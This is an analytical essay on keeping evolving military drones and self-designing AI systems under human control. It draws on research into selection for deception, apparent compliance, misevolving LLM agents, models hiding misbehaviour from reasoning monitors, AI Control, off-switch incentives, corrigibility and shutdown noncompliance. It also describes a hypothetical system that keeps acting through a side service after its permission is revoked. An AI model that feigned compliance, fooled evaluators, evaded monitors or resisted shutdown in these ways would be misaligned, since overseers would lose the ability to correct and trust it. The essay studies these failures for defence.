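Animal breeders choose among small random variations, but when machines design their own successors, people decide only which of those designs to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and no line returns to an earlier program. Humans cannot change what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

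Fitness can fall indefinitely in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor and each is worse than the last, the humans have nothing better to choose. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, so a program that performs very well but designs poor successors eventually loses to a mediocre one that designs good ones. Operators who score only the current drones would miss this.

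Harris proves a more encouraging result under two extra assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies of it. The population's average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach. In the drone factory, this would mean always setting aside some exact copies of each design. But if disobedience scores well, the locked copies will preserve it too.

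To see what happens when human judges can be fooled, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

Here $f_C$ is what a program earns by real capability and $f_D$ is what it earns by deceiving its evaluators. If programs inherit the two traits independently, selection drives both to their maximum. For example, if real work can earn up to 10 points and deception up to 4, the population approaches 14 points, with programs that deceive their evaluators as well as doing real work. Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, because an automatic score doesn't reward fooling a person.

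He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the score, and the cases from Lehman and colleagues show how readily this happens. Sims, Weimer and Feldt all used automatic scores, and their programs exploited them even though there was no human judge to deceive. The drone factory's problem also comes from an objective measure, its count of returning drones. Replacing judges with sensors therefore stops programs from deceiving judges, but programs can still exploit the score unless the sensors measure what the operators want.

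Harris also warns that good average fitness does not guarantee a good outcome when one bad program can cause a catastrophe. This applies to armed robots more than to most software. His model leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour and the mixing of two parents' designs. It also fits an ordinary drone factory less well than AI research, because small random changes to a design file are closer to biology than to his tree. It would fit better if the army let AI systems design the next generation of drones.

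### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A second model, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), accounts for inspectors' mistakes. This November paper is separate from Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian adaptation. In the model, humans judge whether AI systems are "self-directed". A self-directed system puts all its resources into its own replication instead of helping people. Any system judged self-directed loses a share $\pi$ of its offspring. Humans misjudge either kind of system with probability $\epsilon$.

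The model has four heritable types. One is openly self-directed, and one complies at a cost $c$ in offspring. A third is self-directed but appears compliant, at a cost $c_D$, while a fourth replicates outside human control, at a cost $c_E$. Real compliance outgrows the other three only if

$$\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon}<\pi<\frac{\min(c_D,c_E)-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

The penalty has a lower limit because it won't deter disobedience if it is smaller than what a system loses by complying. It has an upper limit because judges sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, and a harsher penalty puts those systems at a greater disadvantage to systems that never get flagged.

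In Lo and Zhao's example, complying reduces a system's potential growth by 10%, appearing compliant reduces it by 15%, and escaping control reduces it by 20%. The judges are wrong 10% of the time. Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At a penalty of 30%, they keep 87.3% of their potential growth, while those that only appear compliant keep 85%. At 90%, compliant systems keep only 81.9% and fall behind.

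Scrapping every rejected drone is a penalty of 100%, well outside that range. Improving inspection is more practical than softening the penalty, because few officers would agree to fly drones that had failed inspection. If the error rate in the example fell from 10% to 5%, the range would have no upper limit, and any penalty above about 11% would favour compliance.

The same paper examines rewards. If humans give extra offspring equal to a share $B$ of normal reproduction, and they identify the right recipients with probability $s$, then full compliance wins when $(2s-1)B\ge c$. (The formula also assumes that humans are no worse at telling the types apart after a shared breakdown.) Obedient drones leave about 9.1% fewer offspring (70 instead of 77). Staff who judged flights correctly three times out of four would have to award at least 18% extra copies to offset this loss. If staff were guessing,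 no reward would be large enough.

Lo and Zhao also consider what happens once control ends. If compliant AIs reproduce 5% less than self-directed ones in each generation, and nothing rewards compliance any longer, the ratio of compliant to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting level in 50 generations. Something similar could happen when a commander suspends inspections during an offensive. If disobedient drones had a 10% advantage per cycle, ten cycles without inspections would multiply the ratio of disobedient to obedient drones by 2.6. Inspections that caught 15% of disobedient drones each cycle would then need another 14 cycles to restore the original ratio.

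These thresholds come from a simplified model, and Lo and Zhao describe them as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows how much appearing obedient would disadvantage a drone lineage, or whether a variant that does so would arise. The point about false accusations probably also holds in more realistic models, because it depends only on some innocent systems being penalized.

### Restraints in self-evolving language-model agents

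Experiments on AI agents offer some evidence on whether trained restraints last. The agents run on large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and follow rules. A "self-evolving" agent then keeps changing as it works, for example by storing records of earlier tasks, writing its own software tools or adjusting its strategy to what has succeeded.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tests two ways in which such an agent might abandon its restraints. In the first, a single agent breaks a rule, receives a high reward and drifts towards breaking it again. In the second, several agents working together imitate a rule-breaker that does well. In experiments on open and closed models, the benefits of alignment training eroded rapidly, and initially aligned models converged towards unaligned behaviour. Current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a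 model learns from rewards, gave only limited protection.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. They found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security flaws when they created tools or reused existing ones. The tool problem is more worrying for a fleet, because many machines can share a flawed tool and later generations can inherit it, whatever the machines' goals are.

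Most of this is closer to learning or self-modification than to evolution. Imitation is more like evolution because successful behaviour spreads from one agent to others, as it would if the factory copied what returning drones had learned.

The agents also differ from drones in what they do and how they fail. They work with text and software, and researchers tested them in environments built to reward misbehaviour. Both papers used models that newer ones have since overtaken. A drone's control program may be far simpler and have no trained reluctance that could weaken. Like the agents, though, a drone that learns in service would need another inspection before the factory copied it.

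Inspecting a system and penalising its misbehaviour can change what it reveals. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in that reasoning. This happened through training, without a population of competing variants, and matches the third type in Lo and Zhao's model.

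### Tying drones to their crews

Operators could let each machine's reproduction depend on how well the people around it do, instead of judging the machine itself. The idea comes from the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, though he did not propose it as a safeguard. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagines a law that gives everybody a personal AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. AI that helped its owner to have children would then spread with the family. Over the generations, selection would act on the human and the device as a pair and make each more dependent on the other.

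Rainey supports the principle with an experiment on bacteria. His colleagues put equal numbers of red and green cells into 60 small wells, where the mixture looks yellow. Green cells grow faster. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using samples of about 100 cells. When they picked the survivors at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours persisted when they kept the yellowest communities. Selection between wells had overcome the green cells' advantage within each well.

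Human generations are too slow for a war, but an army could apply the principle to drone crews. Each crew would have its own line of drones, and the factory would give more places to the lines whose crews achieved their objectives. Suppose two crews have 500 drones each, with 20% disobedient in one and 60% in the other. The first has twice as many obedient drones and destroys twice as many targets, so it gets two-thirds of the next 1,000 places. Within each crew, disobedience still spreads:

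| | First crew | Second crew | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedient before | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the next batch | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Disobedient after | 21.6% | 62.3% | 35.1% |

Disobedience falls across the fleet even though it rises within both crews. The army only needs to know whether each crew took its objective, which is much easier to find out than what each drone did.

The method works only while crews differ. If both had started at 40%, disobedience would have risen to 42% in each crew and in the fleet. Rainey's small samples kept producing differences between wells by chance. To get the same effect, the factory would have to start each crew's new batch from a few parents, and would lose some useful variety. Luck and terrain also affect which crews succeed, so a good line could die out because its crew was assigned a difficult sector.

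Rainey is uneasy about his own scenario because he expects people to become dependent on their devices, and he worries that states or political and religious groups could tamper with what passes from one generation to the next. The military version has a further drawback, because selection would favour drones that served their crews, and a crew's interests are not always those of the government it fights for. Drones bred for years to bring one unit success might be reliable in battle but very hard to take away from that unit.

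### Whether partial control is worse than none

Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control is worse than none, though they accept that further evidence could change their minds. Their warning applies to every method described so far.

Some of the later work supports them. In Lo and Zhao's example, a 90% penalty leaves the systems as self-directed as they would have been without any penalty, but they now look compliant, so humans can no longer see how self-directed the systems are. Similarly, Ofria's first test showed no fast replicators while they filled the population.

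The bench test in the drone factory had a better result. With no inspection, the twenty disobedient drones would have become a majority in about 41 cycles. The test eliminated one kind of disobedient drone and slowed the spread of the other, which took about 104 cycles to become a majority. That left 63 more cycles in which somebody might notice that the fleet was avoiding radar. The operators would be worse off than with no test only if the drop from six rejections to one made them so confident that they waited more than 63 extra cycles to look.

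## Monitoring and shutting down robots in the field

The factory's bench test misses the radar-shy drones, so the operators would have to discover them in the field and then stop them. An order to "shut down" the fleet could mean any of four things:

| Order | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building | No new robots appear, but existing ones carry on | Control of every place that builds robots |
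| Stop evolving | All new robots match one version | A version the operators trust, and no copying of programs between robots |
| Stop the mission | Robots break off and land or go home in working order | A message that arrives, and robots that act on it |
| Disable the robot | The robot can no longer move or fire | A cut-off that its program cannot override, or weapons that can reach it |

The first two orders take days or weeks to change the fleet, too slow to help an officer whose drones are attacking the wrong target. Stopping the mission is faster, but it depends on each drone's receiver and control program, and both can evolve. A separate relay that cuts power to the weapon or the motors bypasses the control program, but it still needs a signal, and a drone whose motors lose power falls on whoever is below. Shooting a drone down doesn't depend on the drone's own systems, but it requires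 a second force that can find and hit it.

Confirmation of a stop order does not prove that the whole system has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator revokes its permission to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a software agent working for the system keeps issuing changes through another service. A fleet in which one drone relayed orders to the others would have the same weakness, because the relay drone could confirm a stop order that the others never received.

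### Logs, lineage records and forecasts

Robots are easier to monitor than animals. Eiben and colleagues point out that engineers can log a robot's communications, actions, sensor readings and even internal processes, though this adds overhead. They also think robots are more likely to escape control by no longer sharing this data than by finding their own way to reproduce. As a partial remedy, they propose a mandatory recorder in every robot, like an airliner's flight recorder.

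A recorder would give the drone factory much of the information it lacks. A drone that stayed outside the defended area would return with a record of its route. The records of drones shot down by air defences would be lost, but those are mostly drones that followed their orders, so the most useful records tend to survive. The recorder has to be separate from the control program, because otherwise a fault in the program could corrupt the evidence of that fault.

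A single log can still be misleading. A radar-shy drone's log shows a radar warning followed by a turn for home, which is sometimes the right response. Suppose 700 drones return each day, and ordinary drones turn back on 5% of flights. If all 700 were ordinary, staff would expect about 35 such logs a day. If ten were radar-shy and always turned back, staff would expect about 45, but chance alone would produce at least that many roughly one day in twenty.

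A lineage record, which lists each drone's ancestors, makes the pattern obvious. If those ten drones share a recent ancestor, staff who group the logs by descent will find one family in which every member turned back. The chance of ten ordinary drones all doing that is about one in ten trillion. Eiben and colleagues note that operators can log the whole family tree of an evolving population, and finding such families is probably the best use for it.

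Eurasia Review argues that when logs are missing, an organisation cannot verify its control of a system and should reduce the system's permissions until it can show that control still works. A factory that followed this rule would not copy any drone whose logs were incomplete, so a variant with a faulty recorder could not spread. But enemy fire also destroys recorders, so the rule would penalise the drones that had flown into the most danger.

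Forecasts are the least reliable of these tools. Nobody can yet predict how real robots will evolve, as Eiben and colleagues admit, and even a simple projection is unreliable. If disobedient drones increased from 10 to 16 in a fleet of 1,000 over five cycles, they would become a majority in about 43 more cycles at the same growth rate. But the second count could easily have been 12 or 20 by chance, which would change the forecast to 119 or 28 cycles, respectively. A projection also cannot include a quirk that has not appeared yet.

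### Tracking and tracing

Writers on autonomous machines often call for "meaningful human control", which people can have without operating a machine directly. Eiben and colleagues use an account by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to follow human reasons and interests. For example, if a commander no longer has reason to attack a building because civilians have moved in, the attack should stop. The second, tracing, requires the behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands how the system works and why its actions matter morally.

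Eiben and colleagues think that a central reproduction facility and good forecasts would help greatly with tracking, because people could see how the population was likely to evolve and intervene. They are less confident about tracing. People design the genetic code and the rules for mutation and recombination, but it is unclear how far those people are responsible for the effects several generations later.

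Suppose a drone from the 48th cycle fires on a friendly vehicle. The lineage record lists every change since the first cycle, but it doesn't identify anyone who understood the resulting design. No engineer chose any of the changes, and each may have been harmless until it combined with the others.

The army could require an officer to approve every new design, which would at least make someone accountable. However, an officer who approved 1,000 designs in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation making a similar point about weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

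It would make more sense to hold an officer responsible for the rule that decides which drones are copied, because an officer can understand which drones the rule favours, even though no one can explain every drone. The same officer could also be responsible for checking whether disobedience was spreading.

### How much harm robots can do before anyone stops them

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. He defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the system's task, surroundings, range and ammunition, how fast it can attack, and how long operators take to correct it.

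Scharre adds up the damage that every weapon of the same type in use could do, because weapons with identical software are likely to have identical flaws. For example, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

His factors suggest a simple estimate of the number of wrongful attacks:

$$H=N\times\min(rT,\;m)$$

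Suppose 50 drones start attacking the wrong targets. Each carries six munitions and strikes once every three minutes. If the operators need seven minutes to notice, three to decide and two to get a stop order through, the drones make 200 attacks before they stop. Better monitoring could shorten that 12-minute delay by up to seven minutes, and a faster radio by at most two. After 18 minutes the drones would have used all 300 of their munitions, so a stop order would no longer prevent any attacks.

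Sometimes an out-of-control weapon stops firing only when it runs out of ammunition. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* describes a South African army exercise in 2007 in which an automated anti-aircraft gun seemed to jam, then swung around and fired all 500 of its rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring 14.

A flaw in an evolving fleet may affect only some of the drones, whereas a flaw in a standard fleet could affect them all. If 5% of 1,000 drones carry the flaw, $N$ is 50 instead of 1,000. But selection can increase that share if the flaw also helps drones to return. If it spreads to half the fleet, the same 12-minute response time will allow 2,000 attacks, and the operators would have to stop the drones in 72 seconds to keep the total at 200. A response time that was adequate when the army tested it can therefore become far too slow, even if the staff and radios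 perform as well as before.

The operators could lower $r$ by requiring a person to approve each attack, which would give that person a chance to halt the drone after a first mistake. If people only supervise, they have to keep up with the machine. Popular Science reports that a soldier may have as little as half a second to override C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming shells. Scharre calls this "the illusion of control" and compares it to an inattentive passenger being free to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic.

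Real response times vary widely. Eurasia Review cites a cyber evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no real-world harm. Staff ended the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, but an hour would have been much too long for the 50 drones.

### The Fire Scout incident

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed robot helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, the Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew northwest instead. IEEE Spectrum, drawing on the New York Times, reports that it travelled another 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington and that the operators took about 30 minutes to regain control. They did so by switching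 to another ground control station.

After one of its unmanned helicopters flew into restricted airspace, the Navy found what it called a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. Popular Science puts the helicopter just miles from the White House, but a Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from Washington, which seems more trustworthy.

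The military had F-16 fighters ready to intercept the MQ-8 Fire Scout. The US Air Force had already been forced to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010).

The Fire Scout's procedure for a lost link failed when its operators could not correct it, and they regained control only through a second ground station. For an armed fleet, 30 minutes without control would have been too long, because the drones in the earlier example use up their munitions in 18 minutes.

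Evolution makes this kind of fallback harder to trust. The instructions for a lost link are part of the program, so they can change from one generation to the next, and nobody can watch the drone carry them out while the link is down. The drone factory would also favour drones that treat a slightly weak signal as a lost link, because they go home early and avoid the air defences. After enough cycles, much of the fleet might turn back whenever reception was poor. The recorder could reveal this if it logged signal strength when each drone turned back.

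### Stop signals and expiring permission

Jamming can block a stop signal. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, lists jammed command links among the reasons an autonomous weapon might not follow orders, along with hacking that turns it against its own side. Jamming is also a reason to make robots autonomous, so militaries have the strongest reason to let them act alone where a stop signal is least likely to arrive.

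Drones can be given permission to attack that expires after a few minutes, so that each one stops attacking unless it receives a new signed renewal. To stop the fleet, the operators stop sending renewals. Jamming cannot keep the drones attacking, but an enemy can use it to block renewals and stop drones that are still obeying their operators.

In the earlier example, suppose the operators send renewals once a minute and jamming lets each drone receive one in five. The operators still need ten minutes to notice the wrongful attacks and decide to end them. The worst case is a faulty drone that received a renewal just before they stopped:

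| Length of permission | Attacks by the 50 faulty drones | Chance that an obedient drone misses every renewal in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 200 | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 250 | 33% |
| 8 minutes | 300 (every munition) | 17% |

In this case, permission lasting eight minutes or more prevents no attacks, while a much shorter one lets the enemy idle much of the fleet by jamming renewals. A stop signal repeated every minute is as likely to get through as a renewal, so about 17% of the faulty drones would still not have received it after eight minutes. Under complete jamming, no drone would ever receive the stop signal, but every permission would still expire on time.

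The operators could make only the weapon depend on their permission, so that a jammed drone could not attack but could still fly home. Each renewal of permission would also need a time stamp, or the enemy could record an old one and replay it.

What a drone does when its permission runs out also determines which drones leave descendants. If it lands where it is, the army probably loses it, so selection will favour drones with broken timers. If it flies home, a broken timer keeps it in danger for longer, so selection works against the fault. However, drones with weak receivers also miss renewals and go home early, so selection could favour them too and, over time, make the fleet safe but useless. This is still a better failure than with a stop signal, where a drone that receives nothing carries on attacking.

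### The off-switch game

Monitoring devices and off switches work only if the robot does not interfere with them. A machine that plans ahead might have a reason to interfere, since it cannot finish its task if someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a machine would leave its off switch alone.

In their game the robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is not negative. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

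$$\Delta=\min\{\,E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\;E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}\ge 0$$

For example, a drone detects a column of vehicles and estimates a 70% chance that they are hostile, in which case an attack is worth 10, and a 30% chance that they are friendly, in which case it is worth −20. Attacking at once is worth $7-6=1$ on average. Waiting for a commander who knows the answer is worth 7, because she permits the attack only if the vehicles are hostile. The advantage of waiting is therefore 6, the smaller of the expected gain from attacking hostile vehicles (7) and the expected loss from attacking friendly ones (6). The drone defers because the commander's decision provides useful information about whether the vehicles are hostile.

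The advantage of waiting shrinks if the commander makes mistakes. If she is right nine times out of ten, waiting is worth 5.7. If she is right only half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 and the drone does better by attacking at once. A drone that is certain the column is hostile also has no reason to wait for a fallible commander, since attacking is worth 10 and waiting 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. In war, garbled replies over a jammed link would weaken the drone's incentive to wait in the same way as the commander's mistakes.

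The result depends on assumptions that later papers question. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot must already be trying to serve the human's interests, and that achieving this is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a warning from the original paper that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding.

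Selection could remove the incentive altogether, because the robot's uncertainty is part of its program and can evolve. Waiting near air defences for a reply is dangerous, so overconfident drones may return more often. If they do, the factory will copy their overconfidence. The theorem takes the robot's beliefs as given, so it offers no protection against evolution changing them.

### Safe interruptibility

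A robot that learns from rewards can learn to avoid shutdown without any concept of its own survival. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it receives no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted it to go outside.

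Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action using the best action available next, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so interruptions affect what it learns. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs for both methods assume that the robot can keep trying every action in every situation, but some of those actions would destroy a combat drone.

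"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a whole pattern of behaviour, can be made safely interruptible. Evolution resembles these methods because it keeps or discards whole programs according to their results. The paper's interruption mechanism is also part of the robot rather than its surroundings, so it could mutate in an evolving robot.

The drone factory can imitate their solution by changing its copying rule. Suppose it copies only drones with a confirmed strike, and the operators recall one flight in ten. A recalled drone then leaves no descendants. A variant that misses every recall order but is otherwise identical leaves $1/0.9\approx1.11$ times as many descendants as the others, so selection favors drones that do not return when recalled. The factory can correct this by giving each recalled drone as many places in the next batch as it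 would have earned on average had it flown on.

This removes the penalty for obeying but adds no reward. If one copy in 1,000 loses the ability to receive recall orders, about 10% of the fleet will have lost it after 100 cycles, so inspectors still have to test for it. A bonus for recalled drones would select against the fault, but it would also favour drones that behaved strangely enough for their operators to recall them.

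### Corrigibility

That unwanted effect of a bonus is part of a broader problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. They looked for goals that would make a system shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The system also had to pass this behaviour on to any new subsystem it created. They found that no proposal met all these requirements.

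*The Veto Variable* describes a later proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. Such an agent would not have to be uncertain about its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. A drone that detected a fault in its targeting should certainly ask to be recalled.

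Passing on shutdown behaviour is the most important requirement for an evolving force. In the drone factory, the drones do not build their successors, so the factory has to preserve the behaviour, and a corrigible parent does not guarantee a corrigible copy. *The Veto Variable* also presents the AI researcher Paul Christiano's optimistic argument that training may keep pushing systems back towards corrigibility if it rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. The same could happen in a breeder setting if inspectors reliably noticed disobedience, but not in a factory that copied whichever drones came back.

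Current AI models sometimes fail to comply with shutdown commands in tests, and researchers are building further evaluations of this behaviour, such as *ShutdownMod* (2026). For drones with simpler programs, a receiver that fails to pick up the shutdown command is a more immediate concern than a program that tries to avoid shutdown.

### When people do not use the switch

Operators may trust a machine too much to interrupt it. In 1988 an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Popular Science reports that the ship's automated radar system had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, and that the crew believed the computer despite conflicting information. An evolving fleet would encourage the same mistake, because its rising return rates would make it seem to be improving while it became less obedient.

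Operators may also notice a problem too late. Popular Science cites a NATO study in which people's performance fell by half when they went from monitoring one drone to two. An officer who notices a problem during a battle still has good reason to hesitate, because a false alarm could ground the drones protecting soldiers. In the earlier example, six minutes of hesitation would allow another 100 wrongful attacks. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential tasks without the AI, so that they can manage without it if they have to switch it off.

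Affection might keep people from closing a reproduction centre, and it could also protect individual robots. Eiben and colleagues suggest that a likeable robot might lead someone to give it extra energy or spare it from being switched off. Soldiers might become attached for better reasons, for example because a line of drones had kept them alive. If a crew hid its favourite drones from a recall, those drones would be as likely to survive it as drones with broken receivers.

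### Whether ending an evolved population would be wrong

Some people might refuse on principle to use a kill switch. Eiben and colleagues raise the possibility that robots that reproduce and evolve would count as a form of artificial life, and that people might feel obligations towards them like those they feel towards whales or dogs. Using the kill switch could then seem more like killing than like turning off a machine. They suggest that this concern could limit human control, but do not claim that the robots would have rights.

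Reproduction and evolution seem a weak basis for such rights. Bacteria also reproduce and evolve, and few people object to killing them with antibiotics. People care about whales and dogs largely because these animals can suffer, and evolving a better wing is not evidence that a drone can. If a later design showed some evidence of suffering, the objection would be much stronger, and it would apply first to the missions, on which the army loses hundreds of drones a day.

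The objection also applies much more strongly to some of the four orders than to others. Closing the factory or copying only one version harms no existing drone, and a recall leaves every drone intact. Operators with doubts could ground the fleet and keep all its design files, which would preserve the lineage and let them rebuild it later. Only disabling drones by force destroys them, and an officer would normally do that to stop them from killing more people.

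## Why one's own evolving force needs the controls used against an enemy

An officer defending a depot against enemy drones plans for what they could do, based on how many there are, how far they can fly and what they carry. The claim here is that an army should likewise plan for what its own evolving drones could do to their operators, whatever it expects them to do.

The claim rests on four premises. Drones that obey their operators may have descendants that don't. The fleet is built to defeat opponents armed much like its operators. Inspection cannot establish how a drone will behave in every situation. A commander who is unsure of a dangerous force's intentions should plan against its capabilities.

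Nobody is publicly known to have argued this for evolving military robots, but two lines of work come close. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe a country's own robots as a possible "insider threat". They fear that a hostile state or a very capable AI could take over millions of robots through a shared flaw. They write mainly about civilian machines such as cars and household robots, and their argument does not involve evolution. However, they judge each robot by the harm it could do if it were turned against its own side, which is much less for a vacuum cleaner than for a humanoid, and so recommend giving each robot only the hardware and software its job requires.

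Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues took a similar view of language models in *AI Control* (2023). They asked how developers could get useful work from a model that might be trying to subvert them. In their experiments, a weaker but trusted model checked code written by a stronger one, while a team of people devised ways for the stronger model to slip flaws past the check. An army could similarly test its safeguards by asking a few officers to plan the worst they could do if they controlled the whole fleet.

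### How well the premises hold

A force that evolves can become disloyal after it passes inspection. Suppose inspectors run a perfect test on 300 of the factory's 1,000 drones and find no disobedient ones. If the fleet had ten, the inspectors would have only about a 3% chance ($0.7^{10}$) of missing them all, so they can be fairly confident that there are fewer than ten. But ten disobedient drones with the usual 10% advantage would grow to about 5% of the fleet after 17 cycles. At one cycle a day, a clean inspection can be relied on for two or three weeks. It would last much longer in a fleet of exact copies, so this argument doesn't justify putting the same controls on every armed robot.

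The fleet's fighting strength matters more for some dangers than for others. Fifty drones that mistake a friendly column for an enemy one can do as much damage as fifty enemy drones. Overthrowing a government is much harder, since drones with a range of 20 km pose little threat to a capital 300 km away.

Inspectors can learn far more about their own side's drones than about an enemy's, because they can read the design files, take the drones apart and fly them thousands of times in simulation. These checks won't find every fault or prove that a drone will always obey, but they should narrow down what the operators have to worry about.

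The argument's weakest step is from capability to restraint. Weakening an enemy is a benefit in itself, whereas weakening one's own fleet loses battles. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of a failure that would kill 500 soldiers, and rationing the fleet's ammunition would halve the deaths. Rationing then saves 2.5 lives a month on average. If it also leads to ten deaths a month because drones run out of ammunition at the front, the army is better off without it. A weaker claim still holds. Operators should study their own fleet's capabilities as carefully as an enemy's, but weigh the losses each restriction would cause.

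They also have means of control that they would never have over an enemy, along with some disadvantages:

| | Enemy robots | Own evolving robots |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Wrecks and guesswork | Complete files and family trees |
| Logs | Intercepted signals | Recorders from drones that return |
| Supplies | Blockade or bombing | An order to the depot |
| Factories | Behind enemy lines | An order to close |
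| Position | Mostly outside the defences | Already inside them |
| Deterrence | Commanders may back down | No commander to deter |

An army that loses control of its own drones is at a serious disadvantage, because their navigation data may include the locations of its bases and sentries may not react to drones they expect to see overhead. Deterrence also fails, because no threat can make a drone with a weak receiver receive its orders.

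### "Second Variety" as a thought experiment

In Philip K. Dick's science-fiction story *Second Variety* (1953), weapons develop themselves and kill the side that built them. The story shows how several sensible precautions could fail together, though it is not evidence about real machines.

In the story, a nuclear war has left the Soviet Union close to victory. United Nations forces respond with "claws", small robots with spinning blades that hunt living things by their warmth. Automatic factories deep underground make the claws, and people stay away from the factories because of the danger. UN soldiers protect themselves with wrist tabs whose radiation disables any claw that comes close. After almost a year, the factories are producing new types of their own. Some look like a wounded soldier and others like a small boy with a teddy bear, so soldiers take them into their bunkers. The new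 types have lead linings, which make the tabs useless, and they kill soldiers from both sides.

The claws keep hunting as their designers intended, and the only change is that a restraint stops working. This isn't rebellion in any obvious sense, because the claws were never loyal. Even the early ones attacked UN soldiers who had lost their tabs. The tab was a poor restraint because it exploited a weakness in the claws' bodies, which the factories could redesign.

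It is less clear whether the claws evolve. Dick never explains how the factories arrive at new designs or why lead linings appear. The American Major Hendricks wonders whether he is seeing evolution and a new species, while a soldier from the other side insists that the claws are "machines with a job". The story is closer to Harris's model, in which programs design their own successors, than to the drone factory, where changes are small and random.

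The UN's monitoring is worse than its tabs. Hendricks sees a type of robot he doesn't recognise, watches it go by and walks on. The Soviet side discovers the new designs first, because they are killing its soldiers, and asks for talks. Hendricks then endangers the UN's leaders, who should be safe on the Moon, by giving his escape ship and the signal that the Moon base accepts to a young woman who has saved his life. She turns out to be the missing second variety. He then realises that the bomb she used against other robots came from a factory that had designed it for that purpose. The varieties have started to fight one another, but this doesn't protect the humans.

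In a comment reproduced by the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick says the story has a different theme: who is human and who only appears to be. The plot needs robots that can pass for people, but the argument about evolving drones doesn't. The unattended factory and the officer who gives away the code are much more believable than those robots.

### How governments guard against their own armies

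Governments have faced a similar problem for as long as they have had armies. In *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes it as a paradox, because a society creates an army out of fear of others and then has reason to fear the army. It needs a military strong enough to do whatever civilian leaders ask, yet obedient enough to do only what they authorise.

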